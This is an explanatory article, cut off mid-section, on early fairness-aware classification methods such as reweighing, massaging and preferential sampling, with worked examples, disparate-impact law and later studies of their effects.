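# Early fairness-aware classification methods: reweighing, preferential sampling, the disparate-impact remover and their contemporaries

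## The problem and how it is measured

Organisations train models on records of past decisions. Where those decisions were unfair to women or to an ethnic minority, the models tend to be unfair in the same way. Fairness-aware classification is the branch of machine learning that tries to prevent this, and researchers devised its first methods between about 2009 and 2015.

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. The early work dealt almost entirely with two categories, a positive outcome that people want, such as a job offer or a loan, and a negative one. To build a classifier, an engineer gives a learning algorithm a table of past cases. Each row holds one person's features, written X, such as education, occupation and weekly working hours, and a label, written Y, which is the recorded outcome. The algorithm searches for a rule that predicts Y from X with as few mistakes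 as possible. The rule then predicts outcomes for people whose outcome nobody knows yet. One column holds the protected attribute, written S, a characteristic such as sex or race on which decisions should not depend. The early papers usually give S two values, which divide people into a favoured group, with the higher rate of positive outcomes in the data, and a deprived group, with the lower rate.

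This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for a decision from bad ones. If a personnel office turned down qualified women for twenty years, being a woman predicts rejection in its files, and a rule that rejects women is more accurate on the recorded labels than one that ignores sex. More records of the same kind do not fix this, and a more powerful algorithm may copy the pattern more closely.

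Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe three situations in which labels are wrong, or are correct but still misleading. One is historical discrimination. In their example, an employment bureau wants to partly automate how it matches candidates to jobs, and it counts a match as successful if the company hired the candidate. For senior board posts, companies had systematically favoured white men. The labels therefore mix employers' legitimate criteria with a preference for white men, and only the legitimate criteria are worth learning.

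Unequal rates can also arise without any mistreatment. For example, several researchers might survey hospital patients, each in a different region, with vague questions such as whether the patient is anxious. If the researcher in the Eindhoven area diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, a model trained on the data will predict unusually high anxiety for people there. Here S is the region, and requiring equal rates across regions reflects domain knowledge, since the analyst thinks the interviewers are more likely to differ than the patients are.

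In the remaining situation the labels are correct. Suppose a bank cannot observe whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss, but family support correlates with ethnicity. A model that uses ethnicity as a proxy then predicts defaults better. Kamiran and Calders quote Turner and Skidmore, who grant that such a policy may be economically rational but add, "But it is still discrimination, and it is illegal." A real example is car insurance, where male drivers have more accidents on record. The European Court of Justice nevertheless ruled in March 2011 that from December 2012 insurers could no longer charge women less.

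A model that departs from prejudiced labels may be closer to the truth, but when the labels are right, as a bank's default records might be, closing the gap between groups makes predictions less accurate. The early methods run identically in both cases because the data look the same.

### The gap and the ratio

Kamiran and Calders illustrate their measure with ten invented job applicants.

| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Outcome |
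|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Native | High school | Board | + |
| M | Native | University | Board | + |
| M | Native | High school | Board | + |
| M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | + |
| M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | − |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | − |
| F | Native | High school | Education | − |
| F | Native | None | Healthcare | + |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | − |
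| F | Native | High school | Board | + |

The share of a group whose recorded label is positive is its base rate. The share to which a classifier gives the positive outcome is its selection rate. The selection-rate gap is a subtraction:

gap = P(prediction = + | favoured group) − P(prediction = + | deprived group)

The gap can also be calculated from the recorded labels, using base rates instead of selection rates. In the table, employers accepted four of five men (80%) and two of five women (40%), so the gap is 40 percentage points. The selection-rate ratio is the deprived group's rate divided by the other group's rate, here 40 / 80 = 0.5. A classifier satisfies demographic parity when the groups' selection rates are equal, which means a gap of 0 and a ratio of 1. In the original papers, the gap appears as "discrimination" or "CV score", and the ratio as "disparate impact" or DI.

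When two groups' selection rates are unequal, the gap between the rates and their ratio can rank cases differently. Rates of 90% and 67% are worse than rates of 4% and 2% by gap (23 points against 2), but better by ratio (0.74 against 0.5).

Kamiran and Calders chose the difference for a statistical reason. An analyst who wants to know whether employers hired men at a higher rate than women would compute a test statistic such as

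t = (x₁ − x₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two hiring rates, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations within each group, and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes. The numerator is the gap. The full statistic indicates whether a difference is likely to be more than chance, while the gap alone expresses how large it is. For the ten applicants t comes to about 1.3, short of the 1.9 or so that a one-sided test at the usual 5% level requires. The same rates among 100 men and 100 women would give about 6.3. Kamiran and Calders assume plentiful data and drop the denominator. They also concede that similar arguments would support a ratio, or a measure from information theory.

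The gap measures the whole difference between groups, whatever its cause. In the table, the three applicants for education jobs were all women and were all rejected, while all four applicants for board jobs succeeded. In the two kinds of job that both men and women applied for, women did no worse than men. Whether the 40-point gap is evidence of discrimination depends on why women applied where they did and why the education employers rejected everyone, which cannot be calculated from the table. Other definitions of fairness use the recorded label as well as the prediction. Equalised odds, for example, compares the groups' error rates.

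### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

The ratio is popular in computing because of American law, which recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group much more than others. This second doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power had required high school diplomas and intelligence test scores, both of which correlated strongly with race. The Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation" (opinion in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*), unless the employer can show business necessity, meaning that the requirement relates to job performance. A disparity in outcomes is therefore not enough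 on its own to establish illegal discrimination.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, included a rule of thumb for judging the size of a disparity in its guidelines on hiring tests (EEOC, 1978). Federal agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for the ten applicants is 0.5, well below that threshold. With men accepted at 80%, the rate for women would have to be at least 64%. That means accepting four of the five women, since accepting three would give a ratio of 0.75.

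The guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions. Smaller differences may count as adverse impact if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers, such as ten applicants, and are not statistically significant. Computer scientists mostly kept the 0.8 threshold without these exceptions. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) define disparate impact in a dataset as a ratio of 0.8 or less, but acknowledge that this leaves out statistical significance and that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula". Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe that many efforts to make models fair refer to the four-fifths rule as a measure of legal compliance. The EEOC now plans to rescind the guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's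 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), though the statutory ban on unjustified disparate impact remains in force.

### Deleting the protected attribute

Deleting the column for sex or race before training can fail to remove discrimination, as the ten applicants show. Suppose an algorithm trained without the sex column learns the simplest useful rule based on job type alone, which is to accept applicants for board and healthcare posts and reject those for education posts. The rule matches nine of the ten recorded outcomes, but it accepts all five men and two of the five women. This gap of 60 percentage points is wider than the 40-point gap in the records.

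Discrimination can persist after the sensitive attribute is removed from the data, because other features stand in for it. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, after the American lenders who refused mortgages by neighbourhood, and so by race, without asking an applicant's race. Some laws, such as Australia's Sex Discrimination Act 1984, also cover less favourable treatment because of a trait that people of one sex generally share, so an Australian employer could not rely on deleting the sex column to comply.

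To measure the effect, Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests on its features, on four datasets. The most important for later work is Adult, also known as Census Income, which has 48,842 records from a US census survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It covers 32,650 men and 16,192 women, and the share earning more than $50,000 is 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women.

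The other three datasets were German Credit, a small set of loan applicants; Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 American communities and groups them by the Black share of their population; and the Dutch census of 2001, where the task is to predict who holds a prestigious occupation and S is sex. Kamiran and Calders trained each tree once with S among its features and once without.

| Dataset | Gap with S (points) | Gap without S (points) | Share of gap remaining |
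|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 11.09 | 9.32 | 84% |
| Census Income | 16.48 | 16.65 | 101% |
| Communities and Crime | 40.14 | 38.07 | 95% |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 | 51% |

Deleting sex did not reduce the gap on Census Income. The gap rose slightly, but Kamiran and Calders report no margins of error, so the rise means little in itself. The remaining features include a person's family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife", so a tree can recover sex almost directly. The Dutch data were the exception. The gap there fell by half, to nearly 18 points, presumably because the other columns carry less information about sex. Kamiran and Calders also tested a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the labels of the seven most similar people on file. Its gap on Census Income was 17.93 points, and removing sex lowered it only slightly.

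As a baseline, Kamiran and Calders deleted S and then the features most correlated with it, one after another. The gap shrank, but accuracy fell too, because a feature such as marital status or occupation carries information about income as well as sex. Almost all the combinations of method and classifier they tested on Census Income did better than this baseline.

### Setting the task

Research on the subject began with detecting discrimination. In 2008 Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini proposed searching records of decisions for discriminatory if-then rules. Their central test compares how often a rule holds with and without the protected attribute in its condition. If a lender refuses 20% of applicants from some district but 60% of the foreign applicants from that district, adding foreign origin to the condition triples the refusal rate, which gives an auditor reason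 to investigate. Their later work also examined the four-fifths ratio as one of a larger family of such measures, as Feldman and colleagues note.

Finding a discriminatory pattern is a separate task from building a classifier free of it. From 2009, a group at Eindhoven University of Technology centred on Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders worked on the second task. They wanted a classifier with high accuracy on future cases and a small gap, and they stated three assumptions in their 2011 article.

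Early researchers still valued accuracy, which they measured as agreement with the recorded labels. Kamiran and Calders admit that this is awkward when the labels themselves are suspect. They argue, however, that any alternative would require guessing which people the records had mislabelled, and that the evaluation would then favour methods built on the same guess. This is reasonable, but where past decisions were biased, part of any accuracy loss reported in this literature may come from correcting unjust decisions.

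Kamiran and Calders also assumed that the classifier should not use S for prediction, although the algorithm may use it during training. A model that uses a person's sex to compensate for past bias could expose its owner to a charge of reverse discrimination. They found it contradictory, too, to use the attribute explicitly when the aim is to make decisions independent of it.

Finally, they assumed that the overall share of positive predictions should stay close to the share of positive labels in the data, because a bank has limited money to lend and a university has limited places. An employer choosing among the ten applicants could reach a gap of zero by accepting four men and four women, or two and two, but the records contain six acceptances, so the assumption leads to three and three.

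Researchers now group the methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data. An analyst can change labels, give some records more weight, duplicate and drop records, or alter the features, and then train any ordinary classifier on the result. In-processing changes the learning algorithm, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal treatment to the quantity it minimises. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs.

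Post-processing is easiest to see with a ranker, a model that orders people by their estimated probability of the positive label. Kamiran and Calders ran a naive Bayes model, a simple probabilistic classifier, on the ten applicants. It gave the men scores of 98, 98, 89, 69 and 30%, and the women 93, 76, 40, 2 and 2%. A single cut-off at 50% accepts four men and two women, while cut-offs of 80% for men and 40% for women accept three of each. Separate cut-offs change the outcomes of the people about whom the model was least certain, so they reduce accuracy less than changing predictions at random. But they require knowing each applicant's sex when the decision is made, which the second assumption rules out. Kamiran and Calders therefore kept them as a theoretical benchmark, and looked for methods that change the training data, which an organisation could use without asking applicants their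 sex.

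## Reweighing

Reweighing changes how much each training record counts when an algorithm learns from the data, and leaves all features and labels unchanged. Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy proposed it in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), a paper for a data-mining workshop in Miami. Kamiran and Calders then developed it in full in the article that contains the example of the ten job applicants.

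### The four weights

Half of the ten applicants are women, and employers accepted six of the ten. If sex and outcome were unrelated, about 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants, or three people, would be accepted women. The records contain two, so reweighing counts each of them as 1.5 people so that together they count as three.

For any group s and label c the weight is

W(s, c) = P(S = s) × P(Y = c) / P(S = s, Y = c)

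The numerator is the share of the data that the combination would have if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually has. A combination rarer than independence implies gets a weight above 1, and a more common one gets a weight below 1.

| Group and label | People | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
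| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |

In the weighted data, the acceptance rate is 60% for both women and men, so the gap between their base rates is zero.

In any dataset, multiplying the observed share P(s, c) by W(s, c) gives P(s) × P(c), so group and label become independent. Adding these products over the two labels gives P(s), so each group keeps its size. Adding them over the two groups gives P(c), so the overall share of positive labels stays the same, as Kamiran and Calders required. Independence and these two sets of totals determine the weighted share of each of the four combinations, so the analyst has nothing to tune. A cruder scheme, with weights proportional to 1 / P(s, c), would also close the gap, but it would give the four combinations equal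 total weight and so set both base rates to 50% whatever the data.

### Weights as costs

Decision trees and naive Bayes models work from counts, such as the number of accepted applicants who wanted a board post. With weighted data, the algorithm adds up weights where it would otherwise count people. Logistic regression and neural networks instead minimise a loss, a number that grows with every wrong or uncertain prediction. There each record's contribution is multiplied by its weight:

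weighted loss = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × loss(yᵢ, predictionᵢ)

Some learning algorithms do not accept weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders duplicated some records and dropped others until each combination of group and label reached its weighted size.

The weights can be read as penalties for mistakes. The penalty is 1.5 for rejecting a woman recorded as accepted and 0.67 for accepting a woman recorded as rejected. For men, the corresponding penalties are 0.75 and 2. Reweighing is therefore a case of cost-sensitive learning, a long-established branch of machine learning for problems where one kind of error is worse than another, as when missing a disease is worse than raising a false alarm.

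This reading shows what the weights do to individual decisions. Suppose a model has S among its features and correctly estimates, for each person, the probability p that the recorded label is positive. Accepting the person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W(s, −), and rejecting has an expected cost of p × W(s, +). Accepting is cheaper when p is above

W(s, −) / (W(s, −) + W(s, +))

The cut-off is 0.67 / (0.67 + 1.5), or about 0.31, for women and 2 / (2 + 0.75), or about 0.73, for men. Without weights it would be 0.5 for everyone. Training on weighted data has the same effect as setting a separate cut-off for each group, which is the form of post-processing that Kamiran and Calders ruled out for practical use. Of the ten applicants, three men and three women have naive Bayes scores above the cut-off for their group.

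A group's cut-off, expressed as odds, equals the group's odds of a positive label divided by the odds in the whole dataset. For women that is (0.4 / 0.6) / (0.6 / 0.4) = 0.44, which corresponds to a probability of 0.31. The group with the higher base rate always has the higher cut-off.

If S is not a feature, as Kamiran and Calders preferred, the model must give a man and a woman with identical features the same prediction. The effect of the weights then depends on what the features reveal about sex. If sex adds no information about the label beyond what the features provide, the cut-off for a given set of features lies between 0.31 and 0.73, and it is closer to 0.31 the larger the share of women among people with those features.

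### Balanced data, unequal predictions

Kamiran and Calders expected reweighing to work because a classifier trained on data without discrimination is "likely" to discriminate less. AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, includes reweighing and describes its purpose as "to ensure fairness before classification". The reweighed training data do meet demographic parity, but the classifier's predictions may not.

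The ten applicants show this. The rule based on job type alone had a gap of 60 points before weighting. In the weighted data, board posts have 3.75 acceptances and no rejections, healthcare posts have 2.25 acceptances and 2 rejections, and education posts have no acceptances and 2 rejections. The majority outcome for each job type is the same as before, so the algorithm learns the same rule and the gap stays at 60 points, even though the weighted training data have no gap. Weighting cannot change the majority outcome for education posts because employers rejected everyone who applied for one.

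Reweighing can change a decision only where the features do not perfectly predict the recorded label. If they predicted it perfectly, every probability would be 0 or 1, so moving a cut-off from 0.5 to 0.31 would affect nobody and the whole gap in the records would remain. If the features carried no information beyond sex, every woman among the ten would have a probability of 0.4 and every man 0.8. Both are above their group's cut-off, so the model would accept everyone and the gap would vanish. Most real datasets fall in between, and reweighing closes part of the gap.

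Selection rates can differ between groups even when group and label are already independent and all four weights therefore equal 1. Suppose two groups each have a base rate of 60%. In the first, everyone has a probability of 0.6 of a positive label. In the second, half the people have a probability of 0.9 and half have 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, a classifier that predicts these probabilities selects everyone in the first group and half of the second.

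Equal base rates mean that the groups have the same average probability. Selection rates can still differ, because they depend on how many people are above the cut-off, which varies with how the probabilities are spread around the average. A group whose members all have the same probability does not always benefit. If both base rates are 40% and the cut-off is 0.5, a group in which everyone has a probability of 0.4 would have nobody selected, while a group split evenly between 0.7 and 0.1 would have half its members selected.

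The size of the effect also depends on the learning algorithm. Blow, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*, found that reweighing helped decision trees most and nearest-neighbour models little. In Kamiran and Calders' own tests, reweighing did less well than massaging and preferential sampling, which both use a ranker to choose which records to change.

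### Who bears the cost

It is hard to judge whether reweighing has helped on real datasets, because nobody knows which labels are wrong. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) therefore used simulated data, with 3,000 datasets for each of six conditions. Each dataset had 10,000 people in two groups, A and B, with 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the population. The positive label was an event that affected 10% of group B and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A. The model's features were group membership and three measurements unrelated to it.

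In this study, a "positive" outcome can be good or bad for the person. In the conditions where group A has the higher rate of positives, the outcome represents an illness such as postpartum depression. Patients benefit from being flagged because they can then receive care, and the worst error is a missed case. Where group A has the lower rate, the examples are mortgage approval and résumé selection. The labels are accurate because a formula generated each person's outcome from the features, with some random variation, so none of the difference between the groups comes from prejudice or poor record-keeping.

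With logistic regression, reweighing roughly halved the difference between the groups in the share of people flagged. The difference fell from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points when A was a minority with more illness, and from 3.8 to 1.7 when A was a minority with less. When the groups had equal rates, reweighing had almost no effect. About half of the difference remained partly because the measurements predicted the event well.

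When the minority had more illness, the difference between the groups' missed-case rates narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three quarters of that change came from the model missing more of the minority's ill members. The share it missed rose from 30.7 to 36.8%, or 82 additional missed cases for every 10,000 minority members. The share of all minority members it flagged fell from 12.6 to 11.1%.

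Under the threshold formula, the cut-off shifts most for a small group with an unusual rate. A large group's cut-off barely moves because the group dominates the overall rate, which is therefore close to its own. The table gives results for logistic regression and covers the group with the higher rate in each condition where the rates differed.

| Size of the higher-rate group | Its rate, and the other group's | Cut-off implied by the weights | Rise in its missed-case rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
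|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the population | 13.5%, 10% | 57% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5%, 10% | 54% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10%, 7% | 54% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10%, 7% | 52% | 2.0 points | 20 |

The two middle rows have nearly the same cut-off but different losses of true cases. Ionescu and colleagues explain that the group with a 10% rate had more of its true cases near the cut-off, so a similar shift lost more of them.

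Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition, so it did not reveal the shift in errors between groups. In the worst case, a population of 10,000 includes 2,000 minority members, 270 of them ill, and 8,000 others, 800 of them ill. After reweighing, the model misses about 16 more of the ill minority members and about 17 fewer of the others who are ill, so the total number of errors hardly changes.

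The researchers repeated everything with five more classifiers: a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting (which adds up many small trees) and a small neural network. Across all six, reweighing raised the missed-case rate of a minority with more illness by 3.9 to 6.2 points. Before reweighing, the decision tree missed almost equal shares of ill people in the two groups, but afterwards the shares differed by 4.3 points.

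These results are persuasive about how the mechanism works, and they closely match the threshold formula. Whether the extra missed cases count as harm depends on how accurate the labels are. In a contrasting example from Ionescu and colleagues, women from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened for postpartum depression, so medical records may show too few cases among them. Reweighing would then raise their predicted risk, perhaps towards the truth. The hiring records in Kamiran and Calders' first scenario are similar, because part of the men's higher rate there is due to favouritism. The simulation also gave every model the group label as a feature. Hospitals often remove race from their models, and the effect may then be different.

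### Large neural networks

When a model cannot fit every training record, weights influence which errors it makes by determining which add the least to its loss. A large neural network can often fit every record, which leaves no errors to trade off. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tests how weights affect a model in that situation.

They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, with 5,000 of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. The effect faded over the 1,000 passes through the data, and for most weights the result ended up indistinguishable from no weighting. By the end, the 17 differently weighted models agreed with one another on 82% of test images on average. Networks with identical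 class weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%, so changing the class weights affected the predictions no more than changing the starting point did. Mislabelling 5% of the training images did not bring the effect back, since the network fitted those too.

Byrd and Lipton based their explanation on theorems about linear models. Once a model classifies every training record correctly, the usual loss keeps shrinking as the parameters grow, and the records closest to the boundary between the classes dominate it. The boundary moves toward the position with the widest margin on either side, which depends on where the records lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the same effect.

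L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, interrupts the drift and restores some of the record weights' influence. Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfactory because the strength of the correction then depends on an unrelated setting. Dropping records from one class, by contrast, did change the trained network's predictions. For large networks, the sampling version of reweighing may therefore be more dependable than the weights.

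In practice, engineers often stop training long before the effect of the weights disappears. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. People usually adapt it to a new task in three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the early benefit with four kinds of handwritten digit, two common ones with 100 examples each and two rare ones with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 of training, common from rare ones by step 150, and the rare ones from each other only at step 183. With weights, it improved on all three distinctions together by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, if some classes are R times as common as others, the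 network learns distinctions among the common classes about √R times as fast. Suitable weights equalise the speeds, but training ends at the same solution with or without them.

Many engineers now keep a large network as it is and retrain only its last layer, which is a simple linear model. Weights do work there, as Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, showed, but they need to be larger than the usual formula implies. Let π be the share of the rarer class and δ the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of records available for retraining. For data that follow bell curves, the weight on the rarer class that equalises the two classes' error rates is

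(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

The first term of the formula is the usual ratio of class sizes. If the rare class makes up 20% of the records (π = 0.2) and there is one input for every five records (δ = 0.2), that ratio is 4, but the full formula gives 7. When δ is more than twice π, no weight equalises the errors.

All four studies weighted classes, such as cats and dogs, and none tested fairness weights. Reweighing enters the loss in the same way, so the same reasoning should apply wherever a network can fit all its training records. A network is less likely to do so with census or loan data, where people with nearly identical features have different outcomes. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, the weights affected the small neural network almost as much as logistic regression, raising the minority's missed-case rate by 5.8 and 6.1 points respectively.

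### Recomputing the weights

Reweighing calculates its weights once, from the recorded labels, and never checks the weights against the classifier's predictions. An obvious improvement is to train a classifier, measure its selection-rate gap, adjust the weights and train again.

In 2018 Alekh Agarwal and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. Their algorithm trains an ordinary classifier many times on cost-weighted data. After each round it raises the costs that counter any remaining violation of the fairness condition, which can be demographic parity or equalised odds. The final classifier is a random mixture of the classifiers from the different rounds. The example with 60% base rates shows why randomness helps. Everyone in the first group has a probability of 0.6, so a cut-off must accept all of them or none. Matching the other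 group's 50% requires accepting half of them at random.

Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum gave a different justification for repeated weighting in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2020). They assumed that unbiased labels exist and that a prejudiced process distorted them only as much as its degree of bias required. Under this assumption, training on the biased labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the unbiased ones. Since the right weights are unknown, the algorithm searches for them over successive rounds, increasing the weight of a group's positive records while its selection rate is too low.

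Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing*, went back to Kamiran and Calders' formula and replaced the recorded label with the prediction. In each round the weight of a group's positive or negative records is multiplied by

P(prediction = c) × P(S = s) / P(prediction = c, S = s)

In the 60% example, the original weights are all 1 and do not change. The new formula starts from selection rates of 100% and 50%. It multiplies the weights of the second group's positive records by 1.5 and those of its negative records by 0.5, which lowers the group's cut-off to 0.25, so people with a probability of 0.3 are selected. The formula would divide by zero for the first group, which has no negative predictions, so Hu and colleagues add a constant to the numerator and denominator. The constant also controls the size of each step.

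They also give more weight to records close to the cut-off. They argue that fixed group weights leave many people just to one side of it, where a small difference between the training data and new applicants can move them to the other. Their results for logistic regression on Adult, a census income dataset, show how much repetition adds.

| Weights | Selection-rate gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
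| None | 16.33 | 84.50% |
| Fixed, as in reweighing | 8.04 | 83.41% |
| Repeated, Jiang and Nachum's method | 1.01 | 82.35% |
| Repeated, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 82.31% |

Fixed weights halved the gap, much as they did in the simulation, and both repeated schemes nearly closed it. Agreement with the recorded labels fell by about two points. On COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants labelled by whether they reoffended, Hu and colleagues' method reduced the gap from 20.45 points to 1.15 with almost no loss of accuracy, while fixed weights reduced it to 15.77. On Adult, fixed weights also widened the difference between men and women in the share of high earners whom the model correctly identified, from 9.1 points to 15.0.

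Repetition makes the method more complicated. The analyst has to train many times and choose settings such as the step size. The resulting weights also fit only one classifier, whereas the four weights from the original method work with any algorithm that accepts weights.

A more recent method, *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives each record its own weight. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one record counted for slightly less. The method estimates each record's effect on the model's errors in each group, then reduces the weights of records that widen the gap between groups, changing the total weight as little as possible within a limit on lost accuracy. With a small neural network on seven datasets, it narrowed all four disparities the researchers measured on every dataset, though sometimes only slightly. The selection-rate gap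 fell from 19.3 to 17.3 points on Adult, with accuracy down by 0.1 points, and from 16.0 to 8.4 on COMPAS, with accuracy down by 0.3. Yang and colleagues also tried weights inversely proportional to the size of each combination of group and label, a cruder scheme that ignores the overall base rate. On Adult, those weights lowered the same network's accuracy by four points and slightly widened the selection-rate gap, to 20.2 points.

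## Massaging and preferential sampling

Reweighing gives everyone with the same group and label the same weight, so a rejected woman who almost got the job counts as much as one who had no chance. But prejudice probably mattered most in the close decisions. Massaging and preferential sampling, two other methods from Kamiran and Calders, therefore use a ranker to score each person's probability of a positive label, then alter only the records closest to the line between acceptance and rejection. Massaging changes the labels of these records, while preferential sampling duplicates or drops them. Focusing on borderline cases should also protect accuracy, as it does with separate cut-offs.

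### Changing labels

Kamiran and Calders introduced massaging in 2009, with a naive Bayes model as both the ranker and the final classifier. Their later article allows any ranker and any learning algorithm. The analyst trains the ranker on the data and uses its scores to order two lists. The promotion list contains members of the deprived group with a negative label, highest score first. The demotion list contains members of the favoured group with a positive label, lowest score first. The analyst changes the labels of the first M people on each list, then trains an ordinary classifier on the altered records.

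M follows from the gap. Let n_b and n_w be the sizes of the deprived and favoured groups, n the total, and p_b and p_w the numbers of positive labels in each group. After M changes on each side, the gap between the base rates is

(p_w − M)/n_w − (p_b + M)/n_b = gap − M × (1/n_b + 1/n_w) = gap − M × n / (n_b × n_w)

Setting this to zero gives

M = gap × n_b × n_w / n

If M is not a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves the deprived group with a slightly higher rate of positive labels than the favored group. Each promotion is paired with a demotion, so the total number of positive labels stays the same. No other way of closing the gap while keeping that total changes fewer labels.

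For the ten job applicants, M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. The promotion list has three women, with scores of 40%, 2% and 2%, and the demotion list has four men, with scores of 69%, 89%, 98% and 98%. Massaging changes the label of the woman with 40% to accepted and the label of the man with 69% to rejected, so three of the five women and three of the five men then have positive labels.

On Census Income, closing the gap of 19.45 points between 32,650 men and 16,192 women takes about 2,105 pairs, or 4,210 changed labels. That is 8.6% of the records, but the changes are large relative to the number of high earners of each sex. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, count 11,687 people in the dataset who earn more than $50,000. The gap implies that about 1,770 of them are women and 9,920 are men. Massaging more than doubles the number of women labelled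 as high earners, so more than half of the women with that label in the new data actually earn $50,000 or less. About a fifth of the high-earning men lose the label.

Kamiran and Calders themselves describe massaging as "rather intrusive". Bantilan (2017) repeats the criticism in *Themis-ml*, a paper about a Python library that includes the method, and adds that massaging defines fairness narrowly, as an equal distribution of benefits between groups.

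How serious it is to change a label depends on what the label records. A hiring label records somebody's decision, which may have been wrong, and changing it amounts to guessing what a fair employer would have decided. An income label records a fact, so a model trained on the massaged census data no longer estimates how many women earn more than $50,000, and reading its probabilities that way would be misleading. Kamiran and Calders compare predictions with the original labels, so their reported accuracy figures do not have this problem.

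The formula also does not account for sampling error in the measured gap. In the German Credit data, which Bantilan used, the share of men with good credit ratings is 7.48 percentage points higher than the share of women, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.35 to 13.61. Massaging would remove all 7.48 points, even if much of the gap were due to chance in the sample of 1,000 borrowers.

### A ranker trained on biased records

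The ranker is trained on the same labels that need correcting, but this is less of a problem than it might seem because women are ranked only against other women on the promotion list. A prejudice that lowered every woman's score by the same amount would not change the list's order.

The order does change if past decisions treated some women worse than others. Suppose employers were most reluctant to hire mothers. The ranker then gives mothers the lowest scores among the rejected women, and massaging promotes them last, although they have the strongest claim to a corrected label. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) similarly warns that sampling methods can pass on biases in the training data if analysts use them carelessly.

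The ten applicants show how this can go wrong. Employers accepted five of the six native applicants (83%) and one of the four non-native ones (25%). Massaging promotes a native woman and demotes a non-native man, so all six natives now have a positive label and all four non-natives a negative one. The simplest rule that fits these labels is to accept natives and reject everyone else. It accepts three men and three women, so the gap in acceptance rates between the sexes disappears, but the gap between natives and non-natives grows from 58 points to 100.

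An example with ten invented people cannot show how often this happens in practice, but it is a risk whenever an analyst corrects for one protected attribute and ignores another. Kamiran and Calders leave the handling of several attributes to future work. They note that black women may be deprived and white women favoured in data where women as a whole are deprived, and in that case a single promotion list for all women could help white women instead of black women.

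### Duplicating and dropping records

Sampling started as a version of reweighing for algorithms that do not accept weights. Kamiran and Calders explain it with an example of 40 people, 20 in each group. Twelve members of the favoured group and eight of the deprived group have positive labels, a gap of 20 percentage points. If group and label were independent, each of the four combinations would contain ten people.

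| Group and label | People | Target | Weight | What preferential sampling does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived, positive | 8 | 10 | 1.25 | Duplicates the 2 with the lowest scores |
| Deprived, negative | 12 | 10 | 0.83 | Drops the 2 with the highest scores |
| Favoured, positive | 12 | 10 | 0.83 | Drops the 2 with the lowest scores |
| Favoured, negative | 8 | 10 | 1.25 | Duplicates the 2 with the highest scores |

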